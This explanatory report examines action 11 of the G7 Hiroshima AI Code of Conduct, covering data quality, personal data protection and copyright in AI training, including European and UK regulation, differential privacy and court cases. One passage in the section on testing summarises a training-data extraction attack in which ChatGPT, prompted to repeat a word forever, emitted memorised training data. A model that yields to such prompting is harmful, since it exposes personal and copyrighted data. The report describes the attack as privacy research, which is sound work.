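# Action 11 of the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct: Data Quality, Personal Data and Intellectual Property in AI Training

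## What action 11 says and how binding it is

Action 11 is the last of eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code), voluntary guidance for organisations that build the most capable AI. It deals with the quality of the data that goes into those systems, the personal details in that data, and the writing, pictures and software in it that belong to other people.

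The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders told ministers to start a "Hiroshima AI process" on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. They listed the safeguarding of intellectual property as a possible topic. On 7 September, the G7 digital and technology ministers (2023) proposed ten principles for developers, none of them about data inputs, and promised to keep considering copyright and data protection. An eleventh principle, on data inputs, appeared in October in the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*. The leaders released the final principles and the more detailed Code on 30 October 2023.

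The Code is for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", including generative AI and foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular jobs). Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may all endorse it. The G7 never defined "advanced", although SIIA (2023), a trade association for the information industry, had pointed out the gap in its comments on the draft principles. In December, G7 ministers (2023) extended the eleven principles, though not the Code, to everyone who develops, supplies or uses advanced AI, where relevant. A firm that only gives someone else's model further training on its own records therefore comes under a principle with the same heading as action 11.

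Developers are to follow the Code "in line with a risk-based approach", which means doing more where a system could do more harm. The G7 also called it a "living document" and promised to update it as necessary. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists official documents up to December 2025, and none of them is a revised Code.

### Training data, personal data and memorisation

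To train an AI model, a developer gathers a very large body of text, images, code and other material, called the training data. A program then processes this data, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the model predicts the data well. Developers copy much of this data in bulk from the public web using automated scrapers.

Scrapers collect web pages without checking who has rights in them. The pages contain addresses, photographs, CVs, court reports and old forum posts, which are personal data if they relate to an identifiable living person, even when they are public. They also contain articles, stories, drawings and software, most of which are protected by copyright as soon as someone creates them, without registration. A developer who wants broad and well-written material will collect a great deal of both personal data and copyrighted work.

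A model mostly keeps statistical patterns from its training data, and nobody could point to a given page inside it. But it can also memorise particular passages closely enough to reproduce them, and a prompt may then draw out a stranger's phone number or several paragraphs of a novel. The EDPS (2025), the EU's own data protection supervisor, lists "overfitting to the training personal data" among the risks of AI systems. Overfitting means fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers, and it makes memorisation more likely. Because models can reproduce what they were trained on, an action about "data input" has to cover outputs as well. A person may also object to the collection of their data, and an author to the copying of their work, even if the model never repeats any of it.

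### The four sentences

The heading of action 11 is an imperative, "Implement appropriate data input measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property", but the four sentences under it are worded more mildly.

Organisations "are encouraged to take appropriate measures" on data quality, both in the training data and in how they collect it. The stated purpose is to "mitigate against harmful biases", so the wording covers errors that fall unfairly on some group of people, but not accuracy for its own sake. Out-of-date addresses, for example, make a dataset poor, but they fall within this purpose only if the errors are unfair to a particular group. Because organisations are only "encouraged" to act, a developer who does nothing breaks no undertaking.

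The action then says that appropriate measures "could include" transparency, "privacy-preserving training techniques" (methods that limit what a model can retain about any one person), "and/or" testing and fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model's behaviour) so that systems do not "divulge confidential or sensitive data". Because of the words "could" and "and/or", a developer may choose one of these measures, all of them, or something else. A published novel is neither confidential nor sensitive, so the testing and fine-tuning described do not cover a model that reproduces one, and transparency is the only listed measure that bears on copyright.

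Action 11 addresses copyright in its sentence on safeguards. Organisations "are encouraged" again, here to adopt "appropriate safeguards, to respect rights related to privacy and intellectual property", and the G7 expressly mentioned copyright-protected content. But the safeguards are for respecting rights, and whether anyone has a right against the use of their work in training depends on national law. Where a country's law lets developers copy works for training, an author may have no right there for a safeguard to protect.

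The last sentence is the firmest: "Organizations should also comply with applicable legal frameworks." The action therefore uses its strongest verb for something developers already had to do. The sentence is still useful to an assessor, because a developer ruled to have gathered its data unlawfully has also fallen short of the Code.

Some other parts of the Code use stronger language, with organisations "committing" to things in actions 1, 6 and 8 but never in action 11. Under action 1, they commit to devote attention in their testing to harmful bias and to breaches of privacy and data protection law, so the two actions are best read together on those points. Under action 8, they commit to research on safety and trustworthiness, with safeguarding intellectual property and privacy among the examples. The Code's commitment to research on protecting intellectual property is therefore firmer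 than its commitment to protecting it.

The October draft was stricter. Its eleventh principle, headed "Implement appropriate data input controls and audits", said developers "should commit to implementing appropriate safeguards" on personal data and protected works. It also called on them to support transparency of training datasets. The Code drops the audits, replaces "should commit" with "are encouraged", and reduces dataset transparency to the word "transparency" in a list of options. It also omits data that "could result in harmful model capabilities", but adds data quality and bias. The comparison is not exact, because the October text was a draft of the principles and not of the Code. The G7 did not go as far as SIIA wanted. The association agreed that developers should have safeguards for personal data and protected works, but argued that courts were still deciding whether feeding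 works into a model is lawful. It asked the G7 to replace the category of protected works with a statement on complying with existing intellectual property law.

Action 11 is weaker than a commitment by developers to protect personal data and copyright, for two reasons. First, governments wrote the Code, and publishing it did not bind any company; in their statement of 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) could only "call on" developers to commit to applying it. Second, even a developer that does commit accepts wording that, on this subject, is mostly encouragement. Some evidence supports a stronger reading, since the heading is an instruction and the preamble includes a call to "abide by" the actions. But the same preamble describes the whole document as voluntary guidance and qualifies that call with "commensurate to the risks".

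The G7 encourages developers to do these things but does not require them to. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert incorrectly describes the companion principles as ones "that developers have to follow". Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, wrote while the text was still in draft that the instrument has no legal force and that people harmed by an AI system could not use it to complain to a regulator or go to court.

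### What the text leaves out

Several things that a person or a publisher might expect to find in action 11 are missing:

- any requirement to ask people for consent before training on their data;
- any requirement to obtain licences from rights holders;
- payment, to anyone;
- a duty to honour opt-outs, the notices by which people or rights holders refuse the use of their material for training;
- disclosure of which datasets a developer used;
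- a test of what counts as "appropriate".

A developer may still adopt any of the first five as its own "appropriate safeguard". The lack of a test for what counts as appropriate is a more serious problem. "Appropriate" occurs four times in the heading and the text but is never defined, and the nearest thing to a standard is the preamble's instruction to act in proportion to risk, which gives little guidance. SIIA had warned that nobody agreed on what a "risk-based approach" was and suggested naming the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, as the reference, but the G7 did not do so. A developer must therefore write its own standard, and an outside assessor can only check whether it has done so, whether its reasons hold up and whether its practice matches.

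Part of the explanation is that the G7 was writing at a high level. The OECD's *Co-generation of data* (2025) introduces principles on copyright and data protection in generative AI for legislators who are drafting actual provisions, and contrasts them with "high-level policy principles, such as the Hiroshima Principles". Its second principle is a "Right to an Economic Share", so payment was under discussion in related policy circles, but action 11 does not mention it.

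### Two meanings of "intellectual property"

In action 11, intellectual property means other people's work, namely the articles, images and code that developers collect. Elsewhere in the Code it means the developer's own. Action 6, on security, covers protection against insiders who might take a developer's "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", such as unreleased model weights, and includes datasets among the things to secure. Action 4, on sharing information about risks and incidents, ends with "Such reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights." The G7 did not specify whose rights, but it probably meant the developer's, since the passage is about what developers disclose to one another, to governments and to the public. SIIA had asked for such a limit in its comments on principle 4, where it wanted disclosure weighed against trade secrets and intellectual property.

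The two meanings can conflict. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawings needs to know what was in the dataset, but the developer may regard the list of sources, and how it filtered and mixed them, as a trade secret. If that secret is protected, she cannot find out whether the developer respected her intellectual property.

The Code supports a developer who refuses to disclose information about its training data less than it might seem. The sentence in action 4 covers reporting on safety, security and incidents, and is hard to apply to training data. But a developer hardly needs that sentence, because the Code lists transparency only as something that measures "could include". Commercial caution seems to affect what companies publish. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) links this caution and company size to the habit of pointing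 readers to outside documents instead of answering directly, though the finding is about reports under the Code in general, not training data in particular.

Two other actions narrow the gap a little, though neither gives the illustrator a right to an answer. Under action 1, developers "should seek to enable traceability" of datasets and of decisions made during development, and should document this. A developer with such records could answer the illustrator's question, or show the records to a regulator in confidence, without publishing the full list. SIIA itself accepted that sharing may be right "with some but not all third parties". Action 5 includes disclosing, "where appropriate", privacy policies covering personal data, user prompts and system outputs. Such disclosure matters most where a developer trains on its users' conversations.

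### One web page, many laws

The preamble also lets jurisdictions take "their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions. At the start of the process, the Hiroshima communiqué had already accepted that policy instruments would vary among the members, and in September the G7 ministers listed the options as legislation, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a mixture. The clause gives this latitude to governments and does not let developers choose the most convenient country's rules. The phrase "applicable legal frameworks" is plural, and a company that collects data in one country and sells its model in twenty may have to comply with several.

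Suppose a scraper copies a reporter's article from a local newspaper's website. The article is about a dispute at a care home and names a resident, her street and her illness.

| | Questions under action 11 | Questions for national law |
|---|---|---|
| The resident | Has the developer removed or masked such details, or limited what the model can retain? Does a prompt with her name bring out her illness? | May the developer use her data without consent? Can she object, or have it erased? |
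| The article | What safeguard respects the newspaper's copyright? Does the model reproduce the text? | Does copying for training need a licence? Does an opt-out on the site bind the developer? |
| The page as data | Do pages like this one give a skewed picture of older or disabled people? | Does discrimination or accuracy law apply to the model or its uses? |
| Openness | Has the developer chosen transparency as one of its measures, and about what? | Must the developer publish its sources, or tell the resident or the newspaper? |

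Protecting one interest in this page may do nothing for another. If the newspaper grants a licence, that largely settles the copyright question but doesn't help the resident. If the developer removes her name and street, she is better off, but almost all of the reporter's prose remains in the dataset.

The answers in the right-hand column also differ between jurisdictions. In the United States, whether the copying is lawful depends on fair use, a defence that judges apply case by case. In the European Union, it depends on an exception for text and data mining, which commercial developers cannot rely on if the newspaper has opted out. A developer could therefore take the same measures under action 11 in both places and break the law in only one.

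## Managing data quality, bias and personal data

Before training a model on the care-home article, the developer decides whether to collect the page, what to record about it, whether to keep it and which details to remove. After training, the developer tests the model, and the resident may contact the developer. Early mistakes are hard to correct after training because a developer can delete a page from a dataset in seconds but cannot easily remove it from a trained model.

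### Choosing sources and recording them

A developer can crawl the web broadly, crawl chosen sites, license collections or buy a dataset that someone else has scraped. Broad crawling is cheap and picks up dialects and subjects that curated collections miss, but it also collects a lot of personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national privacy regulators agree common positions, prefers narrower collection. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), open for comment until 30 October, suggest setting precise collection criteria, keeping an inventory of the data, and leaving out sites that routinely hold certain kinds of data. A developer following that advice might exclude a patients' forum but would probably still include a local newspaper's site.

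A developer that hires someone else to scrape data is typically still the "controller", the party answerable under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it decides how and why the scraping happens, as Rijo (2026) explains in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*. The EDPB's draft also covers companies that scrape only to fine-tune an existing model.

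A useful record for each document lists its web address, the collection date, the site's terms on that date and the version of every filter applied to it. The EDPB recommends timestamps for accuracy, because a person described in a document may since have moved or recovered from an illness. Keeping these records takes storage and engineering time. A developer without them may not notice a problem until a regulator asks which sources contained health data, or a newspaper asks for its pages to be removed and nobody can find them.

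### Filtering and deduplication

Raw web text is full of menus, spam and filler, so developers discard much of it. They filter pages using lists of banned words, simple rules such as a minimum sentence length, or a small model (a classifier) that scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developer considers good.

These filters can remove the language of minority groups. Google built C4, an English dataset, from a 2019 web crawl and discarded every page that contained a word from a blocklist of mostly obscene and sexual terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021), which used software to estimate each document's dialect, found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White American English. The blocklist was also especially likely to remove pages that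 mentioned sexual orientation, including many that were not offensive.

The dialect labels are estimates and C4 is old, so these rates will not apply to current datasets, but the same problem can occur in them. A classifier that favours encyclopaedia prose may well give low scores to writing that resembles speech. Developers can check for this by keeping a sample of rejected pages and comparing rejection rates by dialect, language and subject. If they then loosen the filter, more abuse and pornography will get through.

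Deduplication has fewer drawbacks. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Katherine Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in the C4 dataset. Models they trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Exact copies are easy to find, but near copies, such as a news agency story published under different headlines, need fuzzy matching. This takes more computing and sometimes discards a document that differs in an important detail. Even after deduplication, a model can memorise a page that occurs only once.

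### Removing personal details

Email addresses and phone numbers follow recognisable patterns, so a pattern-matching program can easily blank them out. The EDPB lists such filters among the measures to apply after collection, along with anonymisation and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes or invented ones). Names, streets and illnesses are harder to detect. Developers look for them with models that tag people and places, but these may mask a prime minister's name in a political report and miss an identifying description such as "the widow in the end house whose tremor is worse". Heavy masking also prevents a model from learning about public figures.

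A failure to protect personal data becomes visible when a model gives out a real person's details. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has warned that extracted training data may include email signatures, passwords and API keys (credentials that one program uses to access another), according to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026).

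### Training with differential privacy

Masking works only on details that the developer manages to spot. Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, whatever it contains. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M a training procedure that involves some randomness, and S any set of models that M might produce. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

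$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, so a smaller epsilon means more privacy. Delta (δ) is the small amount by which the probability may exceed that limit, and developers should set it far below one divided by the number of records.

If ε = 1 and δ is small enough to ignore, the multiplier is e, about 2.72. If training without the care-home article has a 1% chance of producing a model that names the resident's illness when asked about her, training with the article has at most a 2.72% chance. Someone who starts at even odds on whether the article was in the data can become at most about 73% sure by studying the model.

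To obtain this guarantee, developers cap how much each example can change the weights at each training step and add random noise to the combined change. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn, so developers compensate with larger batches and more computing.

Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with one billion parameters (weights), in this way from the start. The model is small by current standards. Google gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). At ε = 2, the multiplier is about 7.4. The guarantee is weaker for a person whose details appear in several sequences. With five sequences, ε rises to 10 and the multiplier to about 22,000, so deduplication matters here too.

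The model's developers acknowledge a "utility gap" between private and ordinary models. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares models by FactScore, the percentage of individual claims in a model's text that a reference source supports.

| Average FactScore (%) | Science topics | AI topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | 50.4 | 51.9 |
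| VaultGemma 1B | 39.5 | 43.2 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 | 39.1 | 27.7 |

Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses the data mixture of the older Gemma 2 series. Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less compute, but it protects only the fine-tuning data, and the VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model private creates "a false sense of security".

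### Testing for bias and leakage

A bias test compares a model's performance across groups, for example by checking whether it misreads African American English more often than other English. An average score hides such gaps. To measure them, a tester has to know which group each person belongs to, but ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation are "special categories" of data that the GDPR in principle forbids organisations to process. The lawyer Jameson observes in *Mind the gap* that none of the exceptions fits model development neatly. The EDPB's draft on scraping allows some processing of sensitive data, but one condition is that the data was collected unintentionally. A developer that deliberately gathers ethnicity labels for a bias test can hardly meet that condition.

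Testers can instead ask volunteers for explicit consent to use their data, but this is slow and yields small, perhaps unrepresentative samples. Or they can give a model the same CV under different invented names and compare the results. This needs no real person's data, but names are a rough proxy for the groups being compared.

In a leakage test, the tester tries to extract training data from the model. A simple method is to enter the opening of a training document and see whether the model continues it word for word. Google did this with VaultGemma, using openings of 50 tokens, and detected no memorisation. In a "membership inference" test, the tester tries to tell from the model's behaviour whether a particular record was in the training data.

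A model can pass tests for training data extraction and still leak that data. Milad Nasr and colleagues, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The chatbot eventually stopped repeating the word and produced training data at 150 times its normal rate. About $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 passages. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats successful testing as evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the developer tried.

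### Objections and deletion requests

Suppose the resident asks the developer to delete her data. With good records, the developer can find the article and its copies and remove them from the dataset, but this does not change the trained model. During training, the article slightly changed a vast number of weights, and later documents changed the same weights again, so the developer cannot simply subtract the article's effect.

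Retraining the model without the article is sure to work, but it costs far too much to do for each request. Developers can instead hold requests until they train the next model, block certain outputs, or try "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress particular content. Blocking is quick, but the EDPB points out that it may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model, so it is poorly suited to models that anyone can download.

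Unlearning can leave a model with some of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of that knowledge, and 83% after their weights were compressed to four bits each, a common way to reduce the cost of running a model. An assessor should ask for leakage tests after unlearning on both the uncompressed and compressed versions.

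### What European regulators require

Under the GDPR, a developer needs a legal basis before it uses personal data. Consent is one, but companies that scrape for AI training often rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB adopted its opinion on the subject on 17 December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, and it recalls a test with three steps:

1. The developer must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
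2. The processing must be necessary, which it is not if a less intrusive method would serve the same interest.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's interest. Regulators consider the kind of data, the likely consequences and what people could reasonably expect.

The third step can be hard, as in the case of the care-home resident, who did not publish the article, has no relationship with the developer and may not know that her illness is online. Safeguards improve the developer's case only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which cover legitimate interest in general and became final on 10 November, tell controllers to carry out and document the assessment before processing starts. The guidelines treat legitimate interest as neither a "last resort" nor an automatic choice.

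Some developers would prefer to show that their finished model is anonymous, so that the GDPR does not apply to it. The EDPB does not treat a model as anonymous merely because it consists of weights. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even by accident. Regulators consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, so anonymity is harder to show for a public model than for one that only the developer's employees can access.

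The opinion also deals with models that a developer trained unlawfully:

| Situation | Position of the EDPB |
|---|---|
| The developer goes on using a model that still contains personal data | Regulators judge case by case how far the original breach affects later use |
| Another company deploys such a model | Regulators consider whether that company properly checked how the developer trained it, including any finding of a breach |
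| The developer makes the model truly anonymous before deployment | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the original breach should not affect that use |

A company that buys in a model therefore has its own reason to ask for the training records.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which it tries to influence products before launch. The process involved about 180 AI products and services, and 72% of the resulting decisions concerned transparency, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Some companies had held information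 back for reasons they thought legitimate, such as keeping fraudsters from learning how a detection tool works. The regulator replied that no later explanation makes up for failing to inform people beforehand. The 72% figure does not measure how many companies ended up complying.

### The UK's ten developers

The UK kept the main structure of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In 2025 the ICO picked eleven developers of foundation models to supervise, based on each one's risk of breaking the rules, share of the UK market and use of riskier kinds of training data. On 8 October 2026 it named ten that had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot, as Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from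 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

The ICO expects developers to identify a lawful basis, be meaningfully transparent, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. The changes include clearer information, stronger ways to exercise rights and tougher checks on safeguards. But Poireault does not match these changes to companies, and the ICO is still monitoring delivery, so a developer's place on the list does not prove that it complies. The ICO thinks current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with UK law and has raised this with the government.

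### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI but lost in court. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, when it had no establishment in the EU. On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew the service there and restored it about a month later, after making changes.

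The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform people properly (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media (Lewis Silkin, *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again*, 2025). OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it.

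The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, cancelling both the fine and the campaign. The court's full reasoning, published in May, was that the Garante had no power to judge OpenAI (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*). Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases, and OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, before the Garante reached its decision (Rijo, *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*). *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026), published a day after the annulment, had described the ruling more broadly, as overturning the substance of the decision.

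The annulment stands unless Italy's Court of Cassation overturns it. OpenAI cannot cite it as a finding that the training was lawful, because the court that issued it did not decide that question.

### The dispute over legitimate interest

Developers argue that getting consent is impractical because they cannot contact the millions of people whose details appear on web pages. They also argue that models need broad data to work well across languages and cultures. Meta made the second argument in April 2025, when it announced that it would train on public posts by adults in the EU. The following month, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop the training, taking the preliminary view that Meta could rely on legitimate interest.

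Critics dispute that scraping is necessary. Respondents to an ICO consultation pointed to alternatives such as licensing data collected directly from individuals, and the ICO now expects developers to show evidence that other methods are unsuitable, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response*. A right to object is also of little use to people who learn of the collection only after training, or never. The argument that asking permission is impractical is strong for strangers' pages on the open web, but much weaker for a company's own users, whom it can ask through an on-screen message.

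As of early December 2026, the EU has not amended the GDPR on this point. In October, the member states' governments agreed a negotiating position on a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its proposed Article 88bis would expressly allow developers to rely on legitimate interest when they process personal data to build and run AI (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The European Parliament should settle its position in February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and negotiations will follow. The part of the package that postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act is already in force.

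The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), objects that the article would automatically make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, even data about people who were never a company's customers. That seems too strong, because Cornelißen describes the article as referring back to the existing legal ground, which includes the balancing test. noyb is more persuasive about the safeguards the governments added. These are a right to object and a duty to take technical and organisational measures, and both already apply under the GDPR. Until the law changes, developers must pass all three steps of the existing test.

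## Protecting copyright and other intellectual property in training data

A developer that passes the three-step test has a legal ground for using the care-home resident's details. Whether it may also copy the reporter's article depends on copyright law.

### What the law permits in each country

Training involves copying. A developer downloads a work, stores it, and copies it again while cleaning the dataset and running the training program. Copyright owners control copying, so a commercial developer needs either a licence or a legal rule that allows copying without one.

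| | Rule for commercial training | Effect of an opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use: judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market | No fixed effect |
| European Union | Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive permits copying of lawfully accessible works for text and data mining | Removes the permission |
| Japan | Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act permits uses that are not meant to let anyone enjoy the expression in a work, unless they unreasonably harm the owner | None by itself |
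| United Kingdom | Section 29A of the copyright act permits mining for non-commercial research only | Makes no difference, since the developer needs a licence anyway |
| Canada | No mining exception; "fair dealing" covers listed purposes such as research | Unsettled |

Japan's rule is the most generous to developers. It allows copying that is not for "enjoying" a work, so a program can extract statistics from a novel because it is not reading it for the story. But 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs placed some training outside the rule, such as fine-tuning a model to reproduce the expression of particular works, or copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. In December 2024, the UK government proposed a copyright exception that would allow commercial AI training unless rights holders opted out. After musicians, writers and publishers objected, ministers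 stopped calling it their preferred option.

EU lawmakers wrote their exception before ChatGPT existed, and rights holders dispute that it covers generative AI. A Hungarian news publisher's suit over Google's Gemini chatbot is the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. On 3 November 2026, the court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, recommended that the judges leave the questions about training unanswered because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He addressed the questions anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the exception generally permits training. The opinion does not bind the judges, who had not ruled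 by early December.

### Acquiring works lawfully

The costliest mistake so far was made by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, in how it obtained books. It bought and scanned millions of printed books, but it also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Three authors sued in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that training on books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

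Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial on the piracy, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement list has 482,460 works, according to the news site Silicon Canals, so before fees the payment for each is

$$\frac{\$1{,}500{,}000{,}000}{482{,}460}\approx\$3{,}109$$

Owners had claimed 440,490 of those works by April. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that claimants share the whole fund after legal fees and expenses, which raises the figure to about $3,405 per claimed work before those deductions. Each 10% of the fund spent on fees and expenses reduces that amount by about $340. US courts can award $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top of the range for wilful infringement, so Anthropic's theoretical maximum exposure was about $72 billion.

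AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* records that Alsup had allowed a class action only on the piracy claims, and only for books with a standard catalogue number and timely US copyright registration. The settlement therefore does not set a price for training on books, and The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that it also set no precedent.

Even Alsup's view of piracy is not settled law. Two days after his ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court considered Meta's downloads from pirate libraries together with the training they were for, rather than as a separate wrong. A developer would be unwise to rely on Chhabria's approach, given what Alsup's cost Anthropic.

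In the EU, the exception covers only works that the developer can lawfully access. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar would exclude obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, and any evasion of technical barriers. Article 4 also lets developers keep their copies only for as long as the mining requires. A permanent library like Anthropic's would therefore be hard to defend in Europe, even if every book in it had been bought.

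A developer should record how it obtained each dataset, exclude known pirate domains, and inspect the datasets it gets from others. For example, some of Anthropic's pirated books came from Books3, a ready-made dataset that circulated widely among AI researchers.

### Reading and honouring opt-outs

Most website operators opt out through robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a site's address. A well-behaved crawler fetches this file first, looks for the group of rules under its own name, and skips the paths that the group disallows. If no group has its name, it follows the group marked with an asterisk. The local newspaper might publish this:

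```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-releases/
```

The first group keeps crawlers in general out of the subscribers' pages. The second keeps GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, out of the whole site. The newspaper needs a similar group for each other company's crawler, and has to find out the name of every new one.

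The third group is a new shared signal, which here refuses training on everything except press releases. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted the draft on 30 October 2026 to the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the same day to honour the signal, but none had started doing so when Sasson (2026) reported the promise two days later in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. Under the draft, a rule for all crawlers does not count as a refusal, so website operators have to add the new group. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and gives no date beyond "the coming months".

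The companies also interpret the signal differently. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google will apply it to "grounding" as well as training. Grounding is when Gemini looks up web pages to answer a question. The newspaper therefore cannot use this signal to keep its articles out of Google's training while still letting Gemini use them to answer questions about the news.

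A crawler that follows every line of the file may still collect the care-home article against the newspaper's wishes. The file governs only the site that publishes it. If another site has republished the article, or a reader has pasted it into a forum, the crawler checks that site's file instead. A new rule also does not affect copies collected earlier, for instance in a web archive that developers still use. The site's operator controls the file, so an illustrator who posts her drawings on a large platform cannot use it to refuse crawlers.

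Developers can obey a site's opt-out file when they collect data and check it again when they assemble a dataset. If they hold an opted-out article or a digital fingerprint of it, they can also use the fuzzy matching they use for deduplication to search for copies on other sites. This search will miss translations and short extracts.

In the EU, owners must make their opt-outs for online works machine-readable. Szpunar accepts robots.txt for this purpose, and Cornelißen reports that Szpunar would even accept a refusal in a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it. Publishers can meet that condition more easily as language models get better at reading contracts, so a developer that checks only robots.txt takes a growing risk.

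### Licensing and harm to the market

A developer needs a licence to train commercially on copyrighted works in the UK, or to train on opted-out works in the EU. The contract should state whether the developer may quote the material in answers or only train on it, and what happens to the data when the term ends. The developer should also check that the seller owns the rights, since a newspaper may own its staff reporters' articles but not a freelancer's photographs.

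In the US, the need for a licence depends heavily on whether the use harms the market for the work. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria thought that a model could flood the market with competing books and so "dilute" sales of the originals, and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. But the thirteen authors who sued Meta offered no meaningful evidence of dilution, so Meta won, and the ruling applies only to those authors. In another case, Judge Alsup rejected the dilution theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more competing books.

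Rights holders have had more success against a direct competitor. ROSS Intelligence built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters service whose editors write "headnotes", short statements of the points of law in court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train the tool, basing many of their questions on headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a ruling that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use of them was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

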